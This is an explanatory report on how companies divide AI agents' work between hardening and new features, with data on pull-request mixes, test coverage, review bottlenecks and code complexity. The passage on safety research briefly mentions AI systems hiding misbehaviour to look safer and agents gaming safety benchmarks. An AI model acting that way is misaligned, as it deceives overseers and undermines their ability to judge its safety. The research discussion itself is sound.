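# How organizations divide automated AI labour between hardening and feature velocity

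## What is being divided when AI labour becomes cheap?

Every organization that makes software divides its effort between adding to the product and looking after what it already has. For most of the industry's history, that effort was engineers' time, which was expensive, and a week spent on security took a week away from something customers had asked for. Since about 2025, AI agents have taken over a growing part of the work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes an agent as a system with a large language model at its core, a goal, and the tools to pursue it. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can plan, act and correct its own errors. Agents now write code, run tests, look for security flaws and carry out research experiments.

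AI's share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and later to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that entered the company's codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Automated labour is the work that AI agents do, measured in tasks, computing time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Hardening is work that makes an existing system safer or more reliable. It covers security, testing, review, bug fixing and clean-up, and, in a company that develops AI models, safety research. Feature velocity is the rate at which an organization adds new functions to its product. The hardening share is the fraction of a resource that goes to hardening. The resource has to be stated because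 the same month of work can give very different fractions depending on which resource is counted.

### Sorting the work

Some work is easy to classify as hardening or feature work. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge guessed that the job would have taken a person four years. It was hardening because it made the service fail less often without giving customers any new function.

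A test that an agent writes along with a new feature is harder to classify. Testing is a type of hardening, but this test mostly protects new code. A company that requires tests with every feature could double both its features and its recorded hardening without changing the older parts of its product. It seems best to count such tests as hardening but report them separately from work on older code, since they offset a risk that the feature itself introduced.

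Refactoring, which means rewriting code without changing what it does, is hard to classify for a different reason. Suppose a team has its agents simplify the code that handles payments. If the team does this because the code's complexity keeps causing wrong invoices, the work is hardening. If the aim is to build next quarter's payment features in half the time, the work is closer to preparation for features, even though the edits could be identical. Refactoring also reduces technical debt, the shortcuts and complexity that make later changes slower or riskier, so it may well serve both purposes. A firm can classify the work by the purpose someone records when assigning the task, which is simple but easy to manipulate. It can also split the cost between the two categories, which is fairer, though the split is rather arbitrary.

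Some AI work is neither clearly hardening nor clearly feature work. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a Google model working unattended for 11 hours on the company's toolkit for building agents. The run cut the time the software takes to prepare a long session by about 40%. It added no new function for users and made the toolkit no safer, though in a product that kept timing out under load the same change might count as a repair. Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report* (2026) adds another category, tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as dashboards and exploratory projects. These made up about 27% of the AI-assisted work in the company's internal research. A company can count work of either kind as features, count it as hardening, or leave it out of the total, and its choice changes the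 share of AI labour that each appears to receive.

AI research has a similar problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites getting systems to follow users' instructions as an example of what safety research can achieve. More people will also pay for a model that follows instructions well, so any rule for classifying such research must specify which effect counts.

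### Why cheap labour does not end the choice

Organizations still have to choose between hardening and features when AI labour is cheap, because agents need little human time but still use compute (computing capacity, usually counted in hours of AI-chip use). In one of Anthropic's experiments, a group of Claude agents worked for 800 cumulative hours on a research problem and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour. That is far less than a researcher earns, but at that rate a thousand agents running day and night would cost around $540,000 a day. The chip time an agent spends hunting for security flaws is also unavailable to any other agent.

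Cheaper AI labour also leads to more work. GitHub, where most of the world's software developers store their code, received roughly one billion code changes in 2025. Anthropic notes that by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week and struggling to add capacity fast enough. Inside Anthropic, employees with capable models came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. The list of things worth doing grew along with the labour available to do them, so somebody still had to decide what to do first.

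People are the other limit, because someone has to specify what an agent should do, check what it did, and answer for the result when it fails. The best recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By October 2026 AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The two main findings on research automation in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) were that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development end to end, and that some components of that work were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

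The two figures on code are compatible because who typed the code and who directed the work are separate questions. The 88% counts changes in which a person took some part, which could be a one-line instruction or two days of redesign, so it does not measure how much human time each change took. In an interview published on 29 November, after the laboratory's finding on acceleration, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's judgement in an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but this one is more recent, and the situation may have changed since the assessment.

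Work often piles up at human review. In the overnight run on Google's toolkit, Weale and colleagues shipped two of the agent's optimizations and rejected four in review. Alex Salkever, writing for AAIF, an industry body for AI agents, reports larger numbers from firms whose engineers were due to speak at its conference. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, handles nearly 10,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a week, too many for human reviewers to check for every fault that might cause an outage. At A Place for Mom, which helps families find care for older relatives, a team working with agents produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months and merged 2,822 of them. Its principal engineer, Austin Brown, worries about what he calls "comprehension debt", where an engineer can ship in two hours what once took two days but may then not understand it well enough to fix it when it breaks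 at night.

The arithmetic behind this review bottleneck is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organization. If writing takes up a fraction *p* of the time a change needs, and agents make the writing *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If writing and checking code each take half the time, agents that write ten times faster make the whole process only about 1.8 times faster. Even agents that write instantly would at most double its speed. Anthropic says it has already seen this effect, with human code review as the new bottleneck.

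Agents can do some of the checking too. When Anthropic ran an automated reviewer over its past code changes, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat service. Automated review eases the shortage of people but uses compute, so agents reviewing code compete for chips with agents writing features.

Automation frees researchers' time but doesn't determine how they divide it between overseeing AI and improving it. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the hours on oversight, meaning understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They add that researchers could equally spend those hours making AI more capable, which would speed up progress and so increase the amount of oversight needed.

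### The measures of a share

The measures can diverge widely, as in this hypothetical firm. In one month, its agents complete 600 hardening tasks, mostly small fixes, that use 10 million tokens each, and 400 feature tasks that use 60 million tokens each. The feature work runs on a large model that needs one chip-hour per million tokens, and the hardening work runs on a small model that needs 0.25. A chip-hour costs $4. The firm also employs 20 engineers at $15,000 a month each, 8 of whom work on security, testing and review.

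| Measure | Hardening | Features | Hardening share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Tokens | 6 billion | 24 billion | 20% |
| Compute (chip-hours) | 1,500 | 24,000 | 6% |
| Staff | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Money (compute and salaries) | $126,000 | $276,000 | 31% |

This firm could correctly announce that most of its agents' tasks go to hardening, and a critic could correctly reply that hardening gets about a sixteenth of its compute. If security scans were long and features small, hardening could easily have the smaller share of tasks and the larger share of compute. Task counts are probably the easiest measure to inflate, since a manager can split one job into five. Compute shows where the agents work but leaves out the people who check them. Staff numbers include those people but leave out the agents' work, and they matter most where human judgement is scarce. Spending puts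 compute and staff on one scale but hides how much went to each.

Companies report AI use in measures that do not match. Meta aimed to have agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups in the last quarter of 2025, then aimed to have 65% of engineers on some teams use AI in the first half of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Because one target is a share of code changes and the other a share of engineers, we can't tell from those numbers alone whether the second was more ambitious. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% covers code that went into production, while its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. Its developers report using AI in roughly 60% of their work but being able to "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their tasks.

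The choice of total matters as much as the choice of unit. AI companies use compute for research, but also for external inference (running models for customers). If research takes 40% of a company's compute and safety takes 10% of the research compute, safety takes 4% of the total. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track the automation of AI research with several metrics together, because no single one captures it. These include the number of researchers, how researchers spend their time, how the company distributes its compute, and how much of its research spending goes to capital instead of labour. A hardening share should likewise be read alongside other measures.

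### Two settings

Ordinary software firms and frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, both have to make this division. They buy or run the same kinds of agents, pay for compute and run short of reviewers. Frontier companies also have ordinary software problems, such as website outages and customer complaints about errors.

An AI company also does research on the models themselves. Capability research makes models more able. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, and it includes alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. When an AI company's hardening share is measured as the fraction of a resource that goes to safety research, it is called the safety share. How far AI already drives this research is disputed. *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues' report on an expert workshop, describes AI systems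 as increasingly integral to the research pipelines of leading AI companies. According to the report, some observers take this as a sign that full automation is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software.

The settings differ in who bears the harm. When an ordinary firm neglects hardening, the first to suffer are usually its customers, and then the firm itself as they leave or claim compensation. Strangers can suffer too, as when a firm leaks data about people who never dealt with it. With frontier AI, the harm may reach most of the world, and the company would bear only a small part of it. Chan and colleagues list among the possible consequences of faster AI research incidents in which people lose control of AI systems, and the earlier arrival of capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction.

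They also differ in how well anyone knows what to do. Hardening ordinary software is an established craft. Engineers know what a missing security check looks like, and they can count the errors again after a repair. Anthropic observes in its trends report that engineers without specialist training can now use agents for security reviews that once needed an expert. Known methods can still run into delays. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing other organizations' software, found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks, and patching them became slower than finding them, but the people who had to write the patches knew what a finished patch was.

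Much of AI safety research has no such end point. Chan and colleagues argue that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure, and they cite attempts by AI systems to hide misbehaviour, which can make a model look safer than it is. An agent can try a thousand variations on a training method and keep whichever scores best on a benchmark. If the safety score is in doubt, the same thousand attempts may only find a better way to pass the test. An hour of automated labour could therefore advance safety less than capabilities, and an equal split of compute would then not produce equal progress. In 2026, Chan and colleagues were still unsure whether AI had raised the output of safety teams by less than that of other teams.

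## Where does AI coding labour go today?

Most of the evidence on how people divide coding agents' work comes from public code on GitHub. Each pull request has a title and a description, so researchers can sort thousands of them by purpose. In the largest sorted sample, about two-fifths of agents' pull requests add features and about a quarter fix bugs. The share that goes to hardening varies by more than ten percentage points depending on how one classifies refactoring and routine maintenance.

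### The mix in public projects

Most of these studies draw on one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Devin and Cursor) had opened by 1 August 2025. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. A language model sorted each pull request in this subset into one category, such as feature, fix or test.

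*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) counts the submissions in each category and calculates the fraction of each agent's submissions that the projects merged. The last column below combines these merge rates across the five agents.

| Type of change | Pull requests | Share of total | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 14,450 | 43% | 71% |
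| Bug fixes | 8,106 | 24% | 65% |
| Documentation | 3,887 | 12% | 84% |
| Tests | 2,356 | 7% | 79% |
| Refactoring | 2,288 | 7% | 70% |
| Routine maintenance and build tools | 1,934 | 6% | 73% |
| Other | 575 | 2% | n/a |

Fixes and tests together make up 31% of the total. Adding refactoring raises the hardening share to 38%, and adding routine maintenance and build work raises it to 44%. All three figures exclude documentation, which makes software easier to use but not much safer.

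These figures are shares of pull requests, which vary widely in size. In *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found that the median Codex pull request without tests changed 39 lines, while the median Claude Code pull request with tests changed 1,736. The table counts every pull request once, whatever its size. AIDev's tables cover comments, reviews and code changes but not tokens or chip time, so they can't show what share of compute goes to hardening.

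The language model's labels are also rough. It labelled some pull requests as tests even though they changed no test files. Haque and colleagues looked at a sample of these and found that about a third changed only documentation or configuration, and another third changed no files.

Project review barely changes the mix of work. Features make up about 43% of what agents submitted and, based on the acceptance rates, about 43% of what projects merged. Bug fixes have the lowest acceptance rate in the table, partly because Copilot wrote a quarter of them and had the highest rejection rate of any agent. Codex, Copilot and Cursor each had a slightly higher acceptance rate for fixes than for features.

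A merge is also weak evidence that anyone checked the work. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found that code became more complex after projects adopted agents.

### How the human mix compares

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) provides a human baseline for an earlier, smaller version of the data. It compares 7,122 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones from popular repositories, this time those with at least 500 stars. Both columns come from the same kind of language-model sorting, and the agent column here weights each agent by its number of pull requests.

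| Type of change | Humans | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 29% | 32% |
| Bug fixes | 27% | 30% |
| Documentation | 8% | 15% |
| Tests | 3% | 6% |
| Refactoring | 6% | 8% |
| Routine maintenance and build tools | 24% | 7% |
| Other | 4% | 2% |

Agents do proportionally more hardening than people only if routine work is excluded. If hardening means fixes, tests and refactoring, it makes up 44% of agents' work and 35% of humans'. If it also includes routine maintenance and work on build tools, it makes up 51% of agents' work and 59% of humans'. Some of the routine work attributed to humans may come from older bots that update software components automatically, because Li and colleagues counted everything the coding agents had not written as human.

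On the matched set of repositories, the AI and human feature shares differ by only about three percentage points. The 43% from the larger sample is not directly comparable with the human 29%, because the two figures come from different sets of repositories.

Li and colleagues report that projects merged human pull requests more often than AI ones, at 76.8% against 65.3% for Codex and 38.2% for Copilot. Documentation was the exception, where both Codex and Claude Code had higher acceptance rates than humans. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found a smaller overall gap in 157 projects, which accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of human ones.

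### Which agents the data capture

Codex wrote 65% of the 33,596 pull requests and 86% of those labelled as tests. Without Codex's pull requests, the share of features falls from 43% to 38%, while the share of fixes rises to 32% and that of tests drops to 3%. The overall mix therefore largely reflects what people asked Codex to do in the summer of 2025.

An AI tool's mix of fixes and features seems to depend a good deal on how people use it. Fixes outnumber features only for Copilot, and Li and colleagues think the likely reason is its close link to GitHub's issue lists, where users report bugs. Maintainers can assign these reports directly to the agent. Copilot's mix may therefore reflect the contents of issue lists more than what Copilot is good at.

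Counts of pull requests also miss much of agents' work, because developers can add a commit (a saved change) to a project without opening a pull request. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents in commit messages, author names and configuration files. They found 886,122 commits by Claude Code, whereas the AIDev sample contains only 459 pull requests by Claude Code. Counting only pull requests would miss 79% of the Claude Code adopters they detected through commits.

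The two routes also seem to carry different work. Khosravani and Mockus found that agents that open pull requests mainly build features, while those that commit from a developer's editor mainly do maintenance. Claude Code falls in their maintenance group, yet more than half of its pull requests in AIDev are features. The split is also somewhat less clear in *AgentPack* (2025), a dataset of changes that agents and people wrote together. Each change could have several labels, and new features were the most common for all three agents, although people used Claude Code for bug fixes more than they used the other two.

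If a lot of maintenance goes in through direct commits, AIDev understates the hardening share. Estimating by how much would require classifying direct commits and pull requests under the same scheme.

### Tests and security work inside other changes

Giving each pull request only one label misses any hardening done as part of a feature. Haque and colleagues checked which pull requests added or modified a test file, whatever their label. The share that did rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Part of the rise came from new agents entering the data, but the share also rose among Codex's pull requests, from 31% in May to 58% in July. Devin's share stayed at around a third.

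Their rates imply that about half of the feature pull requests, roughly 7,300, came with tests. That is three times as many pull requests as the whole "tests" category contains. Most of this testing protects new code, but a count that leaves it out still misses a lot of hardening.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), the best and most recent comparison with humans, studied 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Agents had a detectable part in 18,375 of them. In the pooled data, agents and humans changed test code at about the same rate, in 60.1% and 59.4% of pull requests respectively.

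The pooled figures were misleading because agents did more of their work in projects that test less. Milanese and colleagues then fitted a model that gave each project its own baseline and compared changes of equal size. In a typical project, 55.0% of pull requests with agent involvement changed tests, against 45.8% of human ones. When a change touched both tests and product code, tests made up about half of the lines agents changed, about six percentage points more than for humans.

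This is a reason to be careful with the human baseline in the previous table, which also pools projects. A three-point difference in features could easily come from which projects adopted agents. Even the within-project result averages over large differences between projects, since agents tested less often than humans in 114 of the 391.

Agents also test differently from humans. Milanese and colleagues found that agents add new tests more often and modify or delete existing ones less often. Adding a test is fairly self-contained, while changing an existing one requires understanding its purpose, so people may be left with the work that needs more knowledge of the project.

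The tests that agents add do not always increase protection. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,387 agent pull requests that changed product code in Java or Python, and 49.6% of them also changed tests. But according to Milanese and colleagues' summary of that work, only 35.9% of the Java changes that included tests, and 22.5% of the Python ones, had agent tests that increased the share of new code run by at least one test. In the rest, existing tests already ran the new code or the new tests missed it.

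Security work also falls into several categories. A patch for a known flaw is a fix, a new login check is a feature, and an update to a vulnerable component is routine maintenance. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, 2026) therefore searched the 33,596 pull requests for security terms and read the 2,598 matches by hand. They confirmed 1,293 as security work, about 4% of the total.

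That is probably a low estimate, since the filter would miss a change that fixes a vulnerability without using any of the search terms. Much of what the filter found was supporting work such as tests, configuration and better error handling. Projects rejected 38.5% of the security pull requests they had closed.

There is no sound human figure to compare with the 4%. Siddiq and colleagues found 634 security changes among 4,306 human pull requests, or 15%, in repositories where agents had already done security work. Such projects probably have more security work than most, so the gap between 4% and 15% is very weak evidence of whether people or agents do more of it.

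### Inside a company

Public projects are an imperfect guide to firms. The median repository in Milanese and colleagues' sample had three contributors and three stars. Such a project has no sales team asking for features and no contract that penalizes an outage. Those pressures could shift a firm's mix toward either features or hardening.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. It also used an automated tool to classify 200,000 transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code from February and August 2025. A transcript could have more than one label. The share labelled as new-feature work rose from 14.3% in February to 36.9% in August, and the share labelled as design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%.

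The order is different in the survey, where about 55% of respondents used Claude daily for debugging, 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for building features. The two results are compatible because the survey counts people, while the transcripts count sessions. An engineer who debugs once each morning and builds features all afternoon counts as a daily user for both tasks.

The growth in feature work also does not show that hardening shrank, because Anthropic's sampling reveals only relative changes. If the total number of transcripts doubled between February and August, the number with no feature work would have risen by almost half even as their share fell from 86% to 63%.

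Small neglected fixes, which Anthropic calls "papercuts", accounted for 8.6% of Claude Code tasks in August. Some of this work is hardening that used to go undone, such as refactoring code to make it easier to maintain. But the category also includes command-line shortcuts and tools for charting performance, which save engineers' time without making any product safer.

The 27% of Claude-assisted work that nobody would otherwise have done was also mixed, including both tedious testing and dashboards. The figure is rough, because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had people choose from five bands, each 20 percentage points wide, and the people most interested in Claude were probably the most likely to answer.

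If cheap agents lead a team to write tests that it would never have paid an engineer to write, hardening's share of tasks rises even though the team does as much feature work as before. The added tests may not be worth much, though. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warns in its survey of AI use that people can look faster because they take on tasks that AI does quickly and that were not worth prioritizing before. Counting such tasks as hardening would overstate how much the hardening work improved the product.

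The mix also varies by team. Building features made up 54.6% of Claude Code use on Anthropic's pre-training team, and much of that was running extra experiments. On the security team, 48.9% of use was for understanding code, often to work out the security implications of a change. A classifier based only on task type would probably not count this work as hardening.

Anthropic gives no matching breakdown of the work its staff did without Claude, so the rise in features may mean that the company built more of them or that engineers handed Claude feature work they had previously done themselves.

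## What happens to quality and speed when code becomes cheap?

In open-source projects, AI coding tools have mostly brought a brief increase in speed and a lasting increase in complexity. One software company that researchers followed for 28 months had better results, doubling its output of code changes without reversing a larger share of them. However, its staff ended up reviewing a much smaller share of the code.

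Most of this evidence comes from difference-in-differences studies, which take the change in an outcome among adopters of a tool and subtract the change over the same months among similar projects or people that had not adopted it. The result is the tool's effect only if the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the tool. Researchers can make this assumption plausible by comparing the groups' trends before adoption, but they can't prove it.

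### Speed and debt in open-source projects

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They found 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and treated the date of that file as the date of adoption. They matched these projects with 1,380 others that had the same main programming language and similar recent activity. They measured quality with SonarQube, which inspects code without running it. SonarQube counts warnings about possible reliability, security and maintenance problems, and scores the code's complexity, meaning how hard it is to follow.

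In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain had faded. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, they added 29% more lines, with no clear increase in commits. Warnings rose by 30.3% and complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed high.

To test whether the debt had caused the slowdown, the researchers fitted a second model, which predicts a project's output from the state of its code a month earlier. In simplified form it is

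log(lines added next month) = −0.718 × log(complexity this month) + 1.044 × *C* + other terms,

where *C* is 1 for a project that uses Cursor and 0 otherwise, and the other terms include the size of the codebase and this month's output. Fast work can raise complexity as well as suffer from it. The model therefore uses only the part of complexity that its values from two and three months before can predict.

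The negative coefficient means that higher debt is associated with slower development later. By this formula, a 41.6% rise in complexity cuts the lines added the next month by about 22%. (The paper gives a 64.5% cut for a doubling of complexity, but its coefficient works out at about 39%.) Cursor has a much larger effect, and would nearly triple the lines added if complexity stayed the same. He, Miller and colleagues calculate that complexity would have to rise by about 300%, or warnings by about 500%, to cancel that gain.

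Technical debt therefore probably explains only part of why the speed gain faded. The researchers suspect that many developers also grew frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects kept some extra speed in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration. That fits the explanation, although developers are also more likely to adjust a tool's settings in months when they are busy coding.

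AI-assisted projects seem to have had more warnings mostly because they had more code. After controlling for codebase size, Cursor has no detectable effect on warnings and raises complexity by only about 9%. This matters for the hardening share because a project that doubles its code without doing more clean-up will fall behind on clean-up, even if its agents write code as cleanly as people do.

Agarwal and colleagues used the same approach to study autonomous agents, which open pull requests. They dated adoption from a project's first agent pull request and separated projects that had never used an AI code editor from those that had. The table shows the agents' average effects beside the Cursor results. "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

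| Tool adopted | Projects | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 806 | +3% (n.s.) | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agents, as the first AI tool | 401 | +36% | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Agents, after an AI editor | 117 | +3% (n.s.) | −6% (n.s.) | +19% (n.s.) | +43% |

Agents sped up development only in projects where they were the first AI tool. Complexity rose in both groups, by about 39% on average, so projects that already had an AI editor became more complex without measurably speeding up. It's not clear that the earlier editor explains the lack of speedup. Those projects were also much more popular, with a median of 423 stars against 68, and large, established projects may accept changes more cautiously. Their complexity was already elevated two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the rise.

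The results behind these averages differ widely between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) returns to the same projects and compares those with and without files of written instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards or rules of behaviour. Among projects where agents came first, complexity rose by 53% without such files and 27% with them, and warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively. Both groups sped up. If the instructions caused the difference, writing them would be a form of hardening that takes little work, since most such files run to only a few pages.

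But the evidence for that is weak. Only 3.8% of the agent-first projects with instruction files had added them before the month agents arrived. The estimates are also imprecise. The gap in complexity is about 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of roughly 0.14, so it could well be chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe their result as a source of hypotheses and note that teams who write such files may also test and review more carefully, or use better models.

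### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized customer-support software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

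The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Only part of that increase came from AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that those methods understate an effect that grows over time. That is plausible, but the size of the gain remains rather uncertain.

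People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, but that is still only about $19 a pull request.

Human reviewers were in short supply. The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. In much of the remaining human review, the reviewer only clicked to approve. Reviewers left written comments on about 39% of pull requests before the change and about 21% after it.

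Suppose the company handled 100 pull requests in early 2025. People would have commented on 39 of them and left 11 without any human review. By April 2026 it would have handled 310, with human comments on about 65 and no human review on about 99. People would have commented on more pull requests, but the number with no human review would have grown about ninefold.

AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of the same size in the same month. Late in the period, the company began letting some changes through with only AI review and automatic approval.

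None of this showed up in the company's basic measures of quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage.

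Other organizations show a milder version of the same shift in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a rate that had barely changed since early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. It fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once, but only about half of that group's work was reviewed before agents arrived. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI.

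Spotify, the music-streaming company, changed its controls in response to a similar surge. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company reviewed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases after its monthly merged changes more than doubled. This is the company's own account, but it shows more coding leading directly to more hardening work.

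### From commits to releases

Merged pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to releases that users can install. They combined public activity with Microsoft's private records of who used GitHub Copilot. They matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI tools undetected.

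Newer tools had larger effects. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the gain shrank at each step from writing code to releasing it. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits, 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%.

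Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. A one-stage version that gives both inputs equal weight shows how it works:

*Y* = (½*A*^*k* + ½*H*^*k*)^(1/*k*), where *k* = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *Y* is finished output, *A* is AI-assisted code, *H* is the human effort of checking and shipping it, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so *k* is −3. If code rises 2.8 times and human effort stays the same, finished output rises by about 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. With σ at 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, under which unlimited code could double output. The estimate implies a tighter review bottleneck than Amdahl's law does.

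If that is right, agents that test and review code well could speed up releases more than agents that write even more of it. But the estimate treats releases as comparable, and developers may have put more changes into each one after adoption. Demirer and colleagues also had to exclude most developers from this part of the analysis, because only those who had made a release shortly before adoption had a baseline.

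More releases have not clearly meant more use, either. The researchers tracked new software on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps grew overall, and sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports a similar surge in public software packages and warns that such counts don't show how much usable software people produced.

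### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of AI's effect on speed range from a slowdown to nearly three times as many commits, partly because the studies covered tools of different ages. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) linked the level of AI use among US programmers at the end of 2024 to 2.4% more commits. That figure averages in light users and non-users, so it isn't directly comparable to an effect on adopters. In METR's randomized trial of early-2025 tools, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. By April 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied.

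Part of the gain came from people becoming more practised, not only from better models. He, Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking for jumps in output after each major model release. But they found an equally large jump after an invented release date in August 2025, when no relevant model came out, so their data can't show how much of the gain came from the models. These estimates also end by spring 2026, and the agents of late 2026 may well be faster.

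AI's effect on output also depends on the setting. At the company, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's participants worked on mature projects, where, judging by the company's results, we would also expect little gain. A volunteer can drop a frustrating tool after two months, whereas the company's engineers had a target to meet and no limit on their AI spending. He, Agarwal and colleagues think their result is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

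Vendors' figures hint that gains vary widely between teams. CircleCI's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) reports that average throughput rose 59% but that almost all of the gain went to the top teams. In an Atlassian survey, the share of developers who said AI saves them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Both companies sell tools to developers, and neither figure isolates the effect of AI, so these findings are leads for better studies to follow up.

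The results on quality conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. The open-source studies tracked warnings and complexity but not reversals. The company study tracked reversals and follow-up fixes instead, so complexity there could have risen by 40% without changing its results.

Review practice could also explain part of the difference. The company used AI to review 84% of its pull requests, and those reviews may have caught faults that an unreviewed open-source project would have merged. The study can't confirm this because the company introduced coding tools and automated review over the same months.

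### Do warnings and reversals measure harm?

Some warnings are false alarms, and SonarQube's total counts a minor maintenance complaint the same as a serious security flaw. Complexity scores have a different weakness, because they were designed for human readers and human-written code. In one controlled experiment that He, Agarwal and colleagues cite, developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than other code. Still, the Cursor study linked both measures to slower work later, so they capture at least some real harm to the project, though not necessarily to its users.

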